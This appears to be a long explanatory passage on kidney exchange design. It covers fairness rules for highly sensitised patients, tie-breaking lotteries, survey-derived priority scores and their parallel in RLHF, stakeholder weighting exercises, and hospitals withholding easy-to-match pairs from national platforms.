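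These figures count planned transplants, most of which never happened. If the four-pair pool has the Alliance's blood-test failure rates, one half for highly sensitised patients and one in twenty for the least sensitised, the three-way swap yields 3 × 0.95³, or 2.57 transplants on average, and the two-way swap that includes patient 4 yields 2 × 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.95. The price of fairness is then 63 per cent instead of 33. But if every transplant had an even chance of going ahead, the two-way swap would yield more on average than the three-way swap, so serving patient 4 would not reduce the expected number of transplants. In the researchers' simulations, when some arrows had a high chance of success and others a very low one, strict priority lost nearly all the expected transplants in some runs, because it forced the program to include transplants that would almost certainly fail.

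### A rule that limits the loss

McElfresh and Dickerson proved that neither rule has a useful worst-case limit on the price of fairness once chains can be long. A non-directed donor might be able either to start a chain of twenty easy-to-match patients or to give to one highly sensitised patient whose own donor suits nobody. Strict priority picks the single transplant, so the price of fairness is 19/20. Multiplied weights do the same if β is greater than 19. Under the American points table, one transplant for a patient with a PRA score of 100 does outscore a chain of twenty patients who earn only the basic points.

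Their alternative is a hybrid rule with a threshold, Δ, which policymakers choose. Let *H* be the number of transplants a plan gives to highly sensitised patients and *L* the number it gives to everyone else. The plan's score is:

- *H* + *L* − Δ, if *L* exceeds *H* by more than Δ;
- 2*H*, if the two numbers are within Δ of each other;
- *H* + *L* + Δ, if *H* exceeds *L* by more than Δ.

The rule selects the plan with the highest score and breaks ties between balanced plans in favour of the larger *L*. In effect, it gives highly sensitised patients strict priority among balanced plans and ranks the rest by number of transplants.

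Suppose one plan has 3 transplants for highly sensitised patients and 7 for others, while a second has 4 of each. If Δ is 1, the plans score 9 and 8, so the program picks the larger plan. If Δ is 3, they score 7 and 8, so the program gives up two of the ten transplants to get a kidney to one additional highly sensitised patient. The program never loses more than 2Δ transplants, so setting Δ at a tenth of the largest plan's transplants caps the price of fairness at 20 per cent.

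The researchers tested the three rules on 314 American match runs from 2010 to 2016, with success probabilities from 0.1 to 1. Even with mild settings, strict priority and multiplied weights led to heavy losses in some runs. The losses were worst when transplants were likely to fail, because the program often reaches highly sensitised patients through longer cycles and chains. The hybrid rule stayed within its 20 per cent cap, but in its worst cases at low success rates, highly sensitised patients got nothing.

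The formula explains some of that. Take a pool where one plan has 9 transplants, all for easier patients, and another has 8, including 1 for a highly sensitised patient. With Δ at 3, these plans score 6 and 5, so the program passes over the highly sensitised patient to gain a single transplant. This happens because the gap between the groups is large in both plans, and the ranking then depends only on the total number of transplants. The rule limits how many transplants are lost, but it protects highly sensitised patients least in the pools where they are furthest behind. The softened form of strict priority guarantees them a minimum share but puts no limit on the loss. I expect most platforms would want some protection of each kind, and neither rule provides both.

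### Fairness between individuals

Giving a group priority doesn't determine which of its members get kidneys. Suppose patient 1 can swap with patient 2 or patient 3, who can't swap with each other. There are two equally good plans, and the solver returns one of them. If the software and the order of the input stay the same, patient 3 may be passed over every time for no medical reason.

Roth and colleagues proposed an egalitarian lottery over the largest two-way plans, which makes patients' chances of a transplant as equal as possible. In this example, patient 1 is certain of a kidney and patients 2 and 3 each have a chance of one half. For larger pools, the method finds the patients with the worst prospects, shares the available places equally among them, sets them aside and repeats the process with the rest. In one of the paper's examples, two patients can swap only with the same sought-after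 patient, so each has a chance of one half. A second sought-after patient can swap with a single patient or with someone in either of two trios. Two members of each trio can swap with each other, and the second sought-after patient can match one more person, so there are five places for these seven patients and each has a chance of 5/7. The lottery doesn't reduce the number of transplants, and patients still can't gain by hiding donors or refusing kidneys.

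With three-way swaps, a lottery can also cost transplants. Chang and colleagues worked through a pool with the same structure as the four-pair one above, and compared different ideas of a fair lottery:

| What the lottery maximises | Pair 1 | Pairs 2 and 3 | Pair 4 | Average transplants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total transplants | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Product of everyone's chances | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2.67 |
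| The lowest chance | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 |

A lottery restricted to the largest plans gives pair 4 no chance at all, because only one plan has three transplants.

The team then built 25 test pools from the Alliance's historical data, each with 200 pairs and 10 non-directed donors. They compared an ordinary solver, the same solver with its variables and constraints shuffled, and a lottery that raises the lowest chances as far as possible without reducing the number of transplants. The lottery gave about a one-in-five chance to pairs that the ordinary solver almost never picked. Shuffling did nearly as well, and it is much easier to add to an existing program. When the researchers used only two-way and three-way cycles, accepting one transplant fewer than the maximum was enough in about half of the pools to give every pair that belonged to a cycle some chance.

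They also simulated 25 monthly batches of new pairs, using the American points. With two-way and three-way swaps, the ordinary solver matched 1,531.3 pairs on average and the lottery matched 1,531.5. Matched patients waited an average of 2.94 months with the ordinary solver and 2.80 with the lottery. One in ten waited longer than 8.03 months with the solver, and one in ten waited longer than 7.46 with the lottery. Shuffling gave almost the same results as the lottery. These gains are modest and might be smaller on a real platform, where pairs that register on different days have different waiting points and so tie less often than pairs that arrive in a batch. Still, shuffling takes almost no extra work, and a platform that records the shuffled order can show later how it broke a tie.

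### Does priority only move the loss to other patients?

Within a single match run, giving priority to hard-to-match patients reduces the number of planned transplants for other patients. With two-way swaps, each patient matched because of priority displaces another. With three-way swaps, the others can lose more transplants than the favoured group gains. In the 73 American runs, the range of results for multiplied weights implies that highly sensitised patients gained up to about 0.9 planned transplants per run, while everyone else lost up to about 1.5.

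The patients who lose out may also be hard to match. In the large-pool model, one way to serve a highly sensitised type O patient with a type AB donor is to break up a three-way cycle and use its type O kidney. That displaces two patients, one of whom also has type O blood and so can accept only type O kidneys. A rule that counts only antibodies as a disadvantage gives that patient no priority for being hard to match.

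The case for giving hard-to-match patients priority depends on what happens to passed-over patients in later runs. Suppose an easy-to-match patient has an even chance of a place in each run, and a highly sensitised patient has a chance of one in twenty. If passed over, the easy-to-match patient waits an average of two more runs and the highly sensitised patient an average of twenty. Giving the highly sensitised patient priority therefore makes the total wait much shorter, even if it displaces two easy-to-match patients. The argument is weaker if runs are months apart, as in Britain, or if displaced patients become too ill for a transplant before they are matched.

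There is little evidence on what happens to displaced patients. The FutureMatch result, in which looking ahead more than made up for the extra weight, concerns the total, not the patients who lost their places. McElfresh and Dickerson left open how priority for one group affects the others in the long run. A platform could find out by re-running past matches without the priority, much as UNOS staff re-ran matches to compare versions of the points table. It could then identify the patients who would have had a place and check its records for how long they went on to wait and how many never received a kidney.

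## Whose values should set the priorities?

Committees set the priorities in today's exchanges. A committee of the American transplant network drew up its points table, and NHSBT ranked Britain's goals. Transplant professionals know which transplants are likely to work, but that knowledge can't determine how much it should matter that a patient has small children. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Rachel Freedman, Jana Schaich Borg, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, John Dickerson and Vincent Conitzer tried to learn the priorities from the public instead. Their work, first published in 2018 and more fully in 2020, is still the main attempt of its kind.

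### Turning choices into scores

The researchers first asked which facts about a patient a policy may use. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each person read about the waiting list for kidneys, then named four attributes that a policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. The researchers kept the three attributes that people most often said to consider: age (80 mentions for and 10 against), health-related habits such as diet and drug use (53 and 5), and general health (44 and 9). People mentioned dependents (18 and 5) and criminal record (9 and 4) much less often. The instructions had used age as an example, which probably inflated its lead, and people may have left out attributes that they would have accepted if asked directly.

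Next, 289 new participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. Every participant judged all 28 pairs, for a total of 8,092 choices.

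They turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every profile *i* has a score *p(i)*, and the model assumes that:

probability that a person chooses *i* over *j* = *p(i)* ÷ (*p(i)* + *p(j)*)

Suppose 100 people compare each pair among patients a, b and c. They choose a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times and b over c 58 times. If we set a's score at 1, the best-fitting scores are 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c. These predict rates of 64, 71 and 59 per cent for the same three pairs. The fit is close but not exact because only the ratios between scores matter, and two ratios can't match these three observed rates.

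The real survey gave these results:

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, past cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, past cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, past cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
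| 70, heavy drinker, past cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

Heavy drinking counted against a patient more than past skin cancer did. By the formula, about 70 per cent of people would choose the second patient in the table over the third.

A score measures how predictably people choose a patient, not how strongly they prefer that patient. The first patient scores about four times as much as the second because roughly 80 per cent of people would choose the first. The researchers warn that this doesn't make saving the first patient four times as important. If everyone in a survey slightly preferred the same patient, the gap between the scores would still be enormous.

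### Breaking ties with the scores

The researchers used the scores only to choose between plans with the same number of transplants. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, *Q*. It then solves the integer programme again, requiring the plan to include at least *Q* patients and weighting each arrow by the score of the patient who would receive the kidney.

Suppose patient 1 can swap with patient 2, a 30-year-old light drinker who has had cancer, or with patient 3, a healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker. Either swap gives two transplants, so the program compares the two patients' scores, 0.236 and 0.103, and picks patient 2. It never gives up a transplant to serve a high-scoring patient. Nobody in the survey had compared two patients of one kind with three of another, so the researchers had no evidence about how people would make that choice.

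To test the method, they simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, assuming that half of all matches went ahead. The program matched about 61.7 per cent of pairs with or without the scores. It matched every profile at about the same rate without the scores, but with them it matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. The scores raised the match rates of the three top profiles and lowered those of the three bottom ones.

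Almost all of this change affected pairs in which the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB, and these patients already had the fewest chances of a match. Other pairs found matches at high rates either way. The priorities therefore barely reduced the chance of a match for a 70-year-old heavy drinker with type A blood and a type B donor, but reduced it considerably for the same patient with type O blood.

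The researchers also replaced the scores with numbers from 1 down to 0.993 that kept the same ranking, and the results hardly changed. When scores only break ties, a survey needs to get the ranking right but not the exact values.

The team did not recommend using these scores in a real exchange. They wanted patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff to take part first, with expert advice on questions such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. The survey also asked participants to imagine allocating a single kidney from a waiting list, but in an exchange each patient brings a donor whose kidney helps somebody else. People might judge a heavy drinker differently if that patient's donor made another transplant possible.

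### Would people choose the same way tomorrow?

A survey that people take once can't show whether they would give the same answers a week later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked 112 people to choose between the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed on a pair, people almost never changed their answer. On controversial pairs, they departed from their own usual answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time, which is a lot for a measure that can't exceed 50 per cent. Accidental choices don't explain this, because in the larger of the paper's two studies people had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time.

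Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found a similar range, 6 to 20 per cent, among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Answers changed more often when more attributes pulled in opposite directions. Models trained on the answers of the most changeable people had error rates 5 to 16 per cent higher than models of the steadiest, and their errors grew over time. Some participants had moved to a simpler rule that used fewer attributes, while others varied without any clear pattern. A designer would want to follow changes that come from further thought and ignore those that come from tiredness, but the two can look the same in a list of choices.

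Interviews give a better idea of how people make these choices. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues asked 20 Americans to explain their decisions aloud. Four changed their minds about whether an attribute mattered. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should not count, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments.

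Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple points system can't represent. One cared whether a patient had children but not how many, because losing a parent is terrible whether the patient has one child or two. A simple points system that adds 10 points for a first child must add another 10 for a second. Another participant gave waiting time more weight when the patients were close on everything else.

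Freedman's team avoided this problem by giving each of the eight profiles its own score. That works for three attributes with two values each, but eight attributes with five values each would produce 390,625 profiles, far too many for people to compare. Any larger version would need simplifying assumptions like those the interviews call into question.

Committee members' judgments probably vary in the same way. A repeated survey at least shows designers which questions people answer consistently, and the designers could leave the others to a lottery. The interviews also support using only the ranking of attributes, since most participants could say which ones mattered more but could not give precise weights.

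### When people would rather not choose

Freedman's participants had to pick one of the two patients. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested whether forcing a choice matters by putting 15 kidney questions to two groups. The first group, of 60 people, had to choose a patient, while the second, of 62, could also flip a coin. In the first group, the more popular patient in each pair got 83 per cent of the votes. The second group chose the coin flip about 30 per cent of the time.

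People who choose a coin flip must often have some reason other than thinking the patients are equal, because neither counting flips as ties nor leaving them out reproduces the result of a forced choice. Counting each flip as half a vote for each patient gives the more popular patients 77 per cent of the votes, and leaving the flips out gives them 89 per cent.

The researchers then compared several explanations on a larger set of answers. Of 106 people who sometimes flipped the coin, 27 per cent best fitted a model in which people flip when the two patients seem about equally deserving, and 21 per cent best fitted one in which they flip when both seem highly deserving. Another 28 per cent best fitted a neural network, which doesn't explain why people flip. Nobody best fitted a model in which people flip unless one patient is better in every respect. The shares are rough because the team had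 only 20 answers from each person, but no single explanation worked for everyone.

Forced choices can also harm particular patients. When the only difference between two patients was that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most flipped a coin when they could. A tie-breaking program that followed the forced choices would rank the heavier drinker lower, so that patient would lose every tie with the other because of one extra drink a week.

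A fairly simple remedy is to offer the coin flip in surveys and have the program draw lots between patients when most people want that. The shuffled solver described in the previous section would do this with little downside. Researchers have since offered language models the same choice, as *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes.

### One score for people who disagree

Even people who are sure of their answers disagree with one another. On two of the pairs in the interviews, the participants split 14 to 6 and 12 to 8. If 60 per cent of a large group choose patient A over patient B, everyone may be torn and lean slightly towards A, or 60 per cent may be certain about A and 40 per cent certain about B. The Bradley–Terry model gives A a score 1.5 times as high as B's in both cases, and a tie-breaking program then picks A every time. If the group is divided, the program never makes the choice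 that 40 per cent of its members want.

*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) reports that models of individual people predicted kidney choices better than a single model of the group in two datasets. Freedman's team discuss building a model of each person and letting the models vote. This keeps people's views separate until the vote, but someone must still decide whether the majority should always win. If 60 per cent of the models favour patient A in a tie with patient B, a lottery could instead pick A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent.

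Some values can't show up in paired choices. Suppose someone wants older patients to get at least a fifth of all kidneys. If researchers ask that person to choose between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old, the answer depends on who gets the other kidneys, which the question leaves out. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) proved that some priorities of this kind can't be detected from people's answers, even when researchers know that such priorities may exist. The fairness rules in the previous section are of this type because they concern a whole plan.

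Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly for their priorities, both in their own words and through structured questions, and using the answers to interpret their choices. They also found in simulations that letting people say they are undecided can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works for real kidney priorities.

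### Answers from people with a stake

Freedman's participants had nothing to gain from their answers, but patients and surgeons do. The American transplant network has asked such people to help set priorities for organs from deceased donors. It is replacing its categories of patients with a single score, which adds up points for urgency, expected survival and other attributes. To help choose the weight of each attribute, it uses the analytic hierarchy process. Participants compare two attributes at a time and rate how much more important one is, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely important), and software turns the ratings into weights. If someone rates urgency 2 against survival and 6 against short transport, and survival 3 against short transport, the weights are 60, 30 and 10 per cent.

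The lung exercise had 196 participants, who spent an average of eight minutes on it, as Alcorn (2020) reports in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*. When the network counted six groups of participants equally, they gave medical urgency a weight of 18 per cent and survival after the transplant 19 per cent. The network's own lung committee gave urgency 27 per cent and survival 10 per cent. The groups also differed when participants divided 100 per cent between urgency and survival alone. Hospital professionals gave urgency 56 per cent, and the general public gave it 36 per cent.

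Anagnostides and colleagues argue that some participants in such exercises will answer to suit themselves. Sharing organs over longer distances helps small rural hospitals and hurts urban ones. Patients and their families benefit when attributes they have get more weight. Hospitals can also push for either one-year or five-year survival as the measure, depending on which makes their own record look better. The researchers cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, according to which, roughly, any voting rule for three or more options, other than a dictatorship, sometimes rewards a dishonest vote.

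The theorem shows that strategic answers can benefit the people who give them, but not how often people give them, and there is little evidence from organ allocation. Anagnostides and colleagues point to a tentative heart survey that produced a weight of 13.9 per cent for patients who had once been living donors. They argue that the weight should be zero for a fixed group of patients, though they accept that a positive weight might encourage more people to donate. But participants may sincerely believe that donors have earned priority. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* (Larkin, 2022) quotes a participant in the network's exercise for deceased-donor kidneys who called a past donor "most deserving of all on the waiting list".

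The lung results are just as hard to interpret. Staff of organ procurement organisations, which arrange the transfer of deceased donors' organs, gave more weight to efficient placement than any other group did. Efficient placement would make their own work easier, but they may know more about how delays waste organs. They also ranked past living donors first, which has no obvious benefit for them, while every other group ranked those donors last or next to last.

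How officials combine people's answers affects how much someone can achieve by answering dishonestly. Suppose ten people set a weight by averaging their answers. Nine say 10 per cent, and the tenth wants 14. If the tenth person answers honestly, the average is 10.4, but if they say 50, it is 14. If officials used the median instead, the result would be 10 in either case. The median works well for a single weight, but it is harder to apply to several weights that must add up to 100.

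Counting groups equally also means that a few determined participants in a small group could have shifted the result noticeably. The kidney exercise had 431 participants, of whom 65 per cent were hospital professionals and about 1 per cent belonged to the general public or "other" group. In the version that counted six groups equally, about four people therefore had as much influence as some 280 hospital professionals. But the exercise doesn't set the policy by itself. Alcorn and Larkin both remind the network's committees that it is not a public opinion survey, and the committees choose which weights to test in simulations. Committee members still need to be wary of their own interests, since many work for transplant hospitals.

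Anagnostides and colleagues would rather ask the public about goals and let a computer find the weights, as in FutureMatch. That gives participants fewer details to manipulate, but people with a stake can still lobby for the goal that suits them.

### The same method in language models

Developers use much the same procedure to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people evaluate a model's answers, often by choosing the better of two. Developers fit a scoring function to those judgments, commonly with the Bradley–Terry model or a similar one, and then train the language model to give answers that score highly.

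Conitzer and Freedman draw the connection themselves. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), they and other researchers argue that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into a group decision, to help decide who should give feedback, what kind to collect and how to combine it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys later such work, including proofs that some ways of combining feedback violate reasonable conditions for a fair vote.

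Like the people in the kidney surveys, people who evaluate a chatbot's answers may change their minds, may prefer not to choose, and may disagree for good reasons. Freedman's team could limit the effect of these problems because their program used the scores only to choose among plans that achieved the largest number of transplants. Developers usually restrict how far training can change a language model, but within that limit training aims for the highest score. The size of the gaps between scores then matters as well as the ranking, and a mild preference that nearly everyone shares can count for more than a strong one that divides people.

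## Why did hospitals keep their easy-to-match patients back?

A platform's algorithm can choose only among the pairs that hospitals enter, whatever its objective and priorities. American hospitals may enter all of their pairs, some of them or none. Many arranged the easy swaps themselves and sent the platforms the patients they couldn't match. Economists have estimated that this prevents hundreds of transplants a year, although the figure depends on a good deal of modelling. Hospitals also had reasons to stay out that were unrelated to the matching rule.

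### Two hospitals and four pairs

In the four-pair pool from the section on fairness, pairs 1 and 4 can swap with each other, and pairs 1, 2 and 3 can form a three-way cycle. Suppose pairs 1 and 4 belong to hospital A, and pairs 2 and 3 to hospital B. If both hospitals enter everyone, the program picks the three-way cycle and produces three transplants. Only one goes to a patient of hospital A, which could have had two by arranging the swap itself. Hospital A therefore keeps its pairs back and swaps them. Hospital B's pairs can't swap with each other, so its patients get no transplants, and the total falls from three to two.

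In *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange*, Ashlagi and Roth (2013) describe keeping easy-to-match patients back as free riding. Hospitals use the shared pool for their hard cases but don't add the easy pairs that would help other hospitals' hard cases. A matching rule is individually rational if no hospital does worse by joining fully than by matching its own patients internally. A program that only maximises transplants doesn't guarantee this. Michael Rees, director of the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation, told them that "competing matches at home centers is becoming a real problem".

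Swapping internally is especially wasteful when it uses up type O donors. A type A patient with a type O donor needs an exchange only if the patient has antibodies against that donor. Platforms have a surplus of the opposite kind of pair, a type O patient with a type A donor. If a hospital enters two pairs with type O donors, each can swap with one of the surplus pairs, which makes four transplants. If the hospital swaps its two pairs with each other, there are only two.

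In practice the gain is smaller, because some pairs never find a match. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019), in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, estimated it from the records of the National Kidney Registry (NKR). The NKR matched about 80 per cent of pairs whose donor had the more widely usable blood type and whose patient had few antibodies. A hospital with two such pairs could do 2 transplants by swapping them internally, or enter them and expect 1.6 for its own patients. Entering them would add about 2.7 transplants across the whole pool, including those 1.6, so the hospital would lose 0.4 transplants and patients elsewhere would gain about 1.1.

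Ashlagi and Roth simulated what happens when every hospital behaves like hospital A. They generated patients and donors using American blood-type and antibody data, gave each hospital ten pairs on average, and allowed cycles of up to three pairs. In one version, hospitals entered all their pairs. In the other, each hospital kept back the largest set of pairs it could match internally and entered the rest. The totals below include the internal swaps.

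| Hospitals | Transplants if all enter everyone | Transplants if all keep pairs back | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4 | 44.8 | 15% |
| 12 | 64.2 | 55.3 | 14% |
| 14 | 76.7 | 66.2 | 14% |
| 16 | 88.8 | 76.9 | 13% |

A hospital did better by keeping its easy-to-match pairs back even when all the others entered every pair in the exchange, and it gained more when the others kept pairs back too. So once the practice has spread, a hospital that stops on its own loses more than it would have at the start.

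The simulation probably overstates the loss for small hospitals. Ten pairs is a lot to have at one time, and Ashlagi and Roth note that no hospital had ever entered more than ten in a month with the NKR or the Alliance. The simulated pools also had no chains, which later accounted for about 90 per cent of the NKR's transplants. Hospitals outside America can have the same incentive. *Designing a kidney exchange program in Germany* reports simulations in which German hospitals could gain by not taking part fully in a national programme, though fewer transplants would take place overall. Allowing three-way swaps and non-directed donors made full participation more attractive.

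### What the transplant records show

Agarwal and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in the records of every American kidney transplant from January 2008 to early December 2014. The national data show which transplants were part of an exchange but not who arranged them, so the researchers also obtained records from the NKR, the Alliance and the government's pilot, the three largest platforms. All the records were anonymous, so they linked the two sets by the blood type, sex and tissue type of donor and patient, and by the date and place of the transplant. They matched about 94 per cent of the platforms' transplants.

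Hospitals carried out 4,376 exchange transplants in those seven years. In 2,719 of them, or 62 per cent, the donor and patient had their operations at the same hospital and none of the three platforms was involved. Over 100 hospitals did some exchanges outside the platforms.

An internal swap isn't necessarily wasteful, since a platform might have proposed the same one. To detect waste in the records, the researchers looked at who received type O kidneys. Type O patients can accept only type O kidneys, so a large pool that aims for the most transplants should give nearly all of them to type O patients. The main exception is a highly sensitised patient of another blood type who might not find any other donor.

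In the hospitals' internal exchanges, 22.8 per cent of type O donors gave to patients of another blood type, compared with 6.5 per cent at the NKR. About half of those NKR kidneys went to patients with a PRA score of 90 or more, but almost none of the hospitals' did. So hospitals were mostly not giving these kidneys to patients who had little chance of another match.

In the internal exchanges, 49.9 per cent of donors but only 40.2 per cent of patients had type O blood, a gap of 9.7 percentage points. At the NKR the gap was 0.5 points. If hospitals had used type O kidneys as carefully as the NKR did, they would have saved 9.2 per cent of 2,719 kidneys for type O patients, or about 250 over the seven years. If each misdirected kidney means one fewer transplant, as in the simple theory of large pools, the hospitals lost about 250 transplants.

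### How the estimate grew to hundreds a year

Those 250 transplants come to only about 36 a year. The same study's main estimate is much larger, at 240 to 500 a year, since it also counts patients who never got a transplant because their hospital's pool was too small.

To measure this, the researchers built a day-by-day simulation of the NKR. Pairs and non-directed donors arrive at the rates in the NKR's records, the program proposes exchanges, and each proposal goes through a review and then blood tests. Some pairs leave before matching. The NKR's data didn't include how often proposals failed or how long the checks took, so the researchers tried different values until the simulation reproduced the real match rates, waiting times and chain lengths. The simulation fit best when the review and the blood tests each took two weeks and one in five proposed transplants failed at each stage. The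 researchers then varied the number of donors arriving each year and counted the transplants.

| Pool | Donors a year | Transplants per donor |
|---|---|---|
| Median hospital | 9 | 0.16 |
| Hospital larger than nine in ten others | 27 | 0.29 |
| Largest internal programme (Methodist, San Antonio) | 109 | 0.42 |
| Half the size of the NKR | about 270 | 0.46 |
| NKR | about 530 | 0.51 |
| Twice the size of the NKR | about 1,070 | 0.55 |

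Small pools do badly because few of their members are compatible with one another. The benefit of adding members shrinks as a pool grows, so a platform gains little by growing beyond the size of the National Kidney Registry.

The records include how many internal transplants each hospital carried out, but not how many pairs it had available. The researchers estimated this by treating each hospital as a small copy of the NKR, with the same mix of patients and equally good software. A hospital with 1.4 internal exchange transplants a year would then have about nine donors. At the NKR's rate, nine donors would produce 4.6 transplants, so the hospital loses about three a year. The losses at 164 hospitals add up to 500 a year, or 63 per cent of the roughly 800 exchange transplants carried out each year.

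The lower estimate of 240 lost transplants a year counts only the clearest cases. Hospitals that used none of the three platforms lost about 126. Hospitals that used only the Alliance or the government's pilot account for another 18, assuming they did all their exchanges at that platform's efficiency. The 17 NKR members that sent the smallest share of their exchanges through the NKR account for another 103. The total is about 30 per cent of the exchange transplants carried out each year.

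The weakest assumption is that a hospital's own pool resembles the NKR's. The NKR's pool may be unusually hard to match because hospitals kept easy pairs back. When the researchers repeated the calculation with pairs from the hospitals that sent the NKR the largest share of their donors, the loss fell to 432. With pairs from the hospitals that sent the smallest share, it rose to 645. Other errors could go in either direction. Some hospitals matched patients by hand or with crude software, which would make them less efficient than the simulation assumes, but an internal exchange is simpler to organise. The calculation also leaves out any extra pairs that hospitals might recruit if exchange rewarded them better. Itai Ashlagi, one of the researchers, had written matching software for several platforms.

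The direction of the result is convincing, since a pool with nine donors a year can't offer many matches. The exact size of the result is much less certain, because only the 36 a year come from kidneys that the researchers could see going to the wrong blood type. The rest depends on pairs that aren't in any record.

### Which pairs reached the platforms

*Tuning the OPTN's KPD Optimization Algorithm* (Stewart, Leishman and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 15 match runs from the government's pilot between May 2011 and May 2012 and found that no hospital had entered any pairs it could have matched by itself.

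That is what free riding predicts, but the pilot was so small that this is weaker evidence than it seems. Leishman and colleagues reported that 128 hospitals had joined by November 2012 but only 79 had entered a pair. Those 79 had entered 610 patients in two years, about eight each, so many may never have had two pairs in the pool that could swap with each other. Some hospitals did have pairs that could swap, though, because American hospitals carried out about 465 internal exchange transplants a year between 2012 and 2014.

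Joining a platform also committed a hospital to very little. According to UNOS, 138 hospitals, or 61 per cent of those with a living-donor kidney programme, had joined the pilot by the end of 2013. The pilot produced 52 transplants that year.

The NKR's pool was hard to match too. Nearly 59 per cent of patients in its pairs had type O blood, but only 32 per cent of their donors did. Some of this gap would exist without withholding, because most type O donors can give directly to their own patient and never enter an exchange. Agarwal and colleagues also found that patients in internal exchanges had an average PRA score of 18, compared with 35 for those transplanted through the NKR. Hospitals would show this pattern if they held back easy pairs on purpose, or if easy pairs were the only ones they could match on their own. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right because they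 didn't have a list of every pair each hospital had.

Ashlagi and Roth think withholding is one of several reasons why exchange pools contain so many highly sensitised patients. If they are right, withholding also increases the number of transplants lost by giving these patients priority, because the proof that this loss is very small assumes a pool with fewer of them.

### Fees, delays and the patient at hand

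Cost also gave hospitals a reason to avoid platforms. Agarwal and colleagues report that the NKR charged about $10,000 a year plus about $4,000 per transplant, and hospitals also had to pay for extra blood tests and staff time. These sums are small compared with the value of a transplant, which they estimate at $1.1 million, mostly from the patient's longer and better life and savings on dialysis. But a hospital receives only $100,000 to $160,000 per transplant, which has to cover its surgical team and other expenses.

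One worked example assumes that a transplant is worth $50,000 to the hospital and that entering a pair costs it $10,000, or a fifth of a transplant. To society, the same $10,000 is worth less than a hundredth of a transplant. The hospital with two type O donors spends the equivalent of 0.4 transplants to enter both pairs, exactly as much as it loses through the matching rule. The dollar figures are illustrative, but they show that a modest expense can matter as much as the algorithm.

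Hospitals' participation in the NKR points to both free riding and fixed costs. Only 41 per cent of the hospitals that did exchanges used the NKR. A hospital with about 250 kidney transplants a year had an 80 per cent chance of using it, and one with about 50 had a 30 per cent chance. Fixed costs better explain why small hospitals stayed away. Free riding can't explain it, since these hospitals had the fewest internal swaps to protect and the most to gain from a bigger pool. But among hospitals that used the NKR, the larger ones arranged more of their exchanges outside it, as one would expect if they kept back the pairs they could match themselves.

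Neither cause explains the differences between similar hospitals. Of the five hospitals that did more than 300 kidney transplants a year, two did over three quarters of their exchanges through the NKR, one did 50 to 60 per cent, one did almost none and one did none. Staff at Cornell, a large hospital that used the NKR heavily, said that contributing to a national pool was a main reason for taking part.

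Surgeons most often cite logistics as a disadvantage of kidney exchange. *The Cost And Logistical Challenges To Kidney Paired Donation* (Yi, Whittaker and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of members of the American Society of Transplant Surgeons, in which 68 per cent of those who answered the question about disadvantages named the difficulty of scheduling operations. Members who didn't take part in exchanges also cited cost, the time a kidney spends travelling, lack of administrative support and mistrust of the surgeons who would remove the kidney elsewhere. Only 157 of 1,222 members replied, and just 13 of them didn't take part, so the survey is weak evidence about the hospitals that stayed out. It also asked about exchange in general, not about why hospitals that had joined a platform sent it only some of their pairs.

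Delay was a serious objection to the government's pilot, where the median time from match offer to transplant was 91 days and most offers never led to a transplant. It was a weaker objection to the NKR. Patients transplanted through the NKR had spent about two months longer on dialysis than those in internal exchanges, on top of an average of 32 months, partly because the NKR patients were harder to match.

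Another motive was the surgeon's duty to their own patients. A doctor whose two patients could swap donors next week would have found it hard to justify entering them in the pilot, where so few patients got a kidney. Keeping them back was good for those two patients, even if it made the pool worse for everyone else. Transplant records can't be used to tell this motive from a wish for revenue, because both lead a hospital to match as many of its own patients as it can and submit the others.

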